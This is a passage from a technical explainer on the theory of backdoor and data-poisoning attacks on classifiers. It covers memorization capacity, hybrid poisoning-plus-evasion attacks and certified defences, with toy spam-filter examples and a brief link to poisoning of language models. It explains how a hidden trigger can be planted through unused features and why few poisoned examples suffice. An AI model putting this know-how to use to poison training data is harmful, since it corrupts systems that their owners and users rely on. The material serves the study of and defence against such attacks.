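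The first two values are equal because the same deletion is best for every email. The best unrestricted trigger makes the sender unknown, which turns some legitimate mail into spam that the filter misses. The best label-preserving trigger removes the attachment. It succeeds on only 25% of emails, but those are all of the spam, so every spam email gets past the filter. Manoj and Blum therefore measure the attack's success only on inputs from the class that the attacker wants misclassified.

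The simple form of the trigger limits the attacker. If t could be any function that moves inputs by at most b, it could change each input differently, and the second and third risks would be equal.

A defender has reason to consider the worst trigger for each input even if the attacker planned to use only one. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports evidence that poisoning creates many effective triggers besides the attacker's own.

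A backdoor stays hidden because the poisoned classifier still works well on unaltered inputs, but none of these formulas requires that. The deletion in the toy example raises the ordinary risk to 21.9%, which the filter's owner would probably notice.

### Room for a hidden rule

A well-hidden backdoor requires a hypothesis that classifies natural inputs correctly and triggered ones incorrectly. Manoj and Blum measure a hypothesis class's capacity for such backdoors by its memorization capacity, which is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true rule on natural inputs with probability 1. This number never exceeds the class's VC dimension.

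For example, suppose 100 of a linear classifier's 1,000 numerical features are always zero in natural emails. The memorization capacity is then at least 100. An attacker can take spam emails, set one of these features to a nonzero value and label the emails "legitimate". To fit these examples, the classifier has to give that feature enough weight to override the others. Its predictions on natural emails need not change, because the feature is zero there.

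Manoj and Blum prove that such an attack exists whenever the capacity for the allowed triggers is at least 1, if the learner returns a hypothesis with the fewest training errors. The number of poisoned examples needed is on the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of honest examples does not appear. This agrees with the finding of Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of documents can poison language models of very different sizes, although the theorem concerns much simpler learners.

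If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's conditions. The capacity is zero for half-spaces bounded by planes through the origin if the data fill a convex region, because moving the boundary then always changes the label of some natural inputs. It is also zero for the toy filter, since all 32 emails occur naturally. The attack on 11111 still works because it deletes an example from a tiny training set, whereas Manoj and Blum's attacker adds examples and has to succeed no matter how many clean ones there are.

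A learner that knows the possible triggers can detect this kind of poisoning with adversarial training. A classifier that resists the triggers still labels spam as spam when a trigger is added, so it disagrees with the false labels on the poisoned examples. Given enough data, adversarial training therefore either produces a classifier without the backdoor or ends with a high training loss, which reveals the poisoning. In Manoj and Blum's experiment on MNIST, this loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

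### Hybrid attacks and the amount of data

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, study a more general attack that needs no unused features. A hybrid attack has two stages:

1. A poisoning attacker, who knows the distribution and the true concept, edits the training set.
2. After training, a test-time attacker sees the hypothesis and any information the first attacker passes on, and moves each test input by up to b.

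The definition of PAC learning stays the same except that error-region adversarial risk replaces ordinary risk. If either attacker does nothing, the definition reduces to learning under the other attack alone.

Their lower bounds apply when the input space is a normal Lévy family and the concept class contains pairs of rules that disagree on very small shares of the inputs, down to about 2^(−n). Half-spaces meet these conditions under Euclidean distance when the data is Gaussian or uniform over a sphere. Monotone conjunctions meet them under Hamming distance when the input bits are uniformly random.

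Suppose first that the attacker changes only the test input, that inputs have 10,000 random bits, and that the learner has a million training examples. One possible rule requires 26 features, and another requires the same 26 and one more. The rules disagree on one input in 134 million, so the training set almost certainly contains no input that distinguishes them. Whatever the learner returns, under one of the two rules it is wrong on at least half of the inputs where they disagree. That is a risk of only about four in a billion, but by concentration of measure, an attacker who can flip about 405 bits can raise it to 99%. That many flips is enough for any set of errors this large. If the learner returns the wrong one of the two rules, the errors are only about 13.5 flips away on average.

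Adding data improves robustness very slowly. With a trillion examples, the same argument with longer rules gives 505 flips instead of 405. In general, withstanding changes to a share ρ of the input requires at least 2^(Ω(ρ²n)) examples, where Ω hides a constant factor. This number grows exponentially with n if ρ is constant. The bound holds even if the learner is allowed an adversarial risk of 90% and may exceed that limit 49% of the time.

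A hybrid attacker can prevent additional training data from helping the learner. Suppose the attacker may remove 0.2% of the training examples. The attacker chooses one rule that uses nine features and another that uses the same nine plus a tenth. The two rules disagree on about 0.1% of inputs, and the attacker removes every training example on which they differ. The learner then can't tell the rules apart, however many examples remain. For at least one of the two rules, if that rule is the correct one, the learner is wrong on at least 0.05% of inputs at least half of the time.

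| Attack | Training examples | Flips that are enough for 99% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time only | 1 million | 405 |
| Test-time only | 1 trillion | 505 |
| Hybrid, removing about 0.1% of the examples | Any large number | 281 |

The difference in flips is modest, but enough honest training data can stop an attacker who changes only the test input. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the learner eventually finds the exact rule, and no altered input can then cause an error. The hybrid attacker prevents this at every training-set size. The removals alone do little harm, because a learner that fits the remaining data is wrong on at most about 0.2% of inputs.

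The removed share can be as small as 1/n^10, and the attacker adds no false labels. For such small shares, the test-time budget must exceed √n by a logarithmic factor. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, the published version, includes this factor in its theorem. But for a given n, the share the attacker can remove must stay constant as the training set grows. For five-bit emails, any two conjunctions disagree on at least 1/32 of inputs, so an attacker who can remove only 1% of a very large training set could not hide the true rule.

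For half-spaces and Gaussian data, the lower bounds apply to at least half of all possible true rules. They depend on the error-region condition, and Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold under the corrupted-instance condition. Earlier work under that condition found that robust learning needs only polynomially more data, but it mostly compared the learner with the most robust hypothesis available, which may have high risk.

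### Certificates for both stages

A certification method is sound if it never gives a false guarantee. Combining separate certificates for the two stages does not give a sound certificate for attacks on both. In the toy example, 11111 could correctly receive one certificate for any number of training edits alone and another for any number of flipped bits alone, yet one training edit and one flipped bit together defeat it.

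Sosnin and colleagues include backdoors in Abstract Gradient Training, their method for bounding every parameter of a model trained on poisoned data. For a model with parameters θ, their backdoor objective is

J(θ) = share of test examples (x, y) for which some x* in V(x) gives a prediction outside the safe set.

V(x) contains the altered inputs the attacker may use, such as all images within some ℓ∞ distance of x. If the safe set contains only the original label y, this is the corrupted-instance condition. The attacker picks the training set that makes J as large as possible, so a sound certificate must bound J from above over every parameter value the attacker could cause and every allowed x* at the same time.

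Suppose a filter blocks an email if its score, w · x, is at least 0.85, where w is a parameter and x is a feature of the email, and both are normally 1. If poisoning can move w anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest possible score for the unaltered email is 0.9, and the filter still blocks it. The same is true if the attacker can move only x within that range. If the attacker can move both, the lowest score is 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, and the email may get through.

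Sosnin and colleagues tested such certificates on their retinal-scan classifier, giving the attacker the same strength in both stages. Even without poisoning, changes of 0.009 per pixel value lowered certified accuracy on triggered images to below 50%, so the test-time stage accounted for much of the weakness.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) also uses intervals and lets the attacker slightly change every feature of every training and test input. Without pretraining, it certified 75% of predictions on a two-dimensional dataset for changes of up to 0.001, and 60% when distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s for changes of up to 0.0001. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these guarantees are weak. Lorenz and colleagues mainly blame loose intervals.

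*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) takes a statistical approach, with random choices in training and random noise on the test input. It defines a prediction as (R, ρ)-robust if it stays the same under any training change of size up to R combined with any input change of size up to ρ. This is the prediction-change condition with two budgets. The certificate uses differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a change in the data can affect a random output. If the filter answers "spam" with probability p on the original data, then after the attack it still does so with probability at least

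e^(−ε) · (p − δ),

where ε and δ describe how strongly the attacker can influence the output. Suppose p is 90%, and each stage alone has ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.02. Then "spam" keeps at least 59% of the probability after an attack on either stage, so it remains the most likely answer. The simplest way to combine the stages adds the two values of ε and the two values of δ, which guarantees only 39%, too little for a certificate. The paper gets tighter results by tracking the smallest possible δ for every ε, and certifies predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against joint attacks.

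All these certificates cover only triggers within the chosen distance. Sosnin and colleagues mention an attack that makes a lane-detection system misread lane markings when a traffic cone is in view. A certificate for tiny changes to each pixel does not cover a trigger like the cone.
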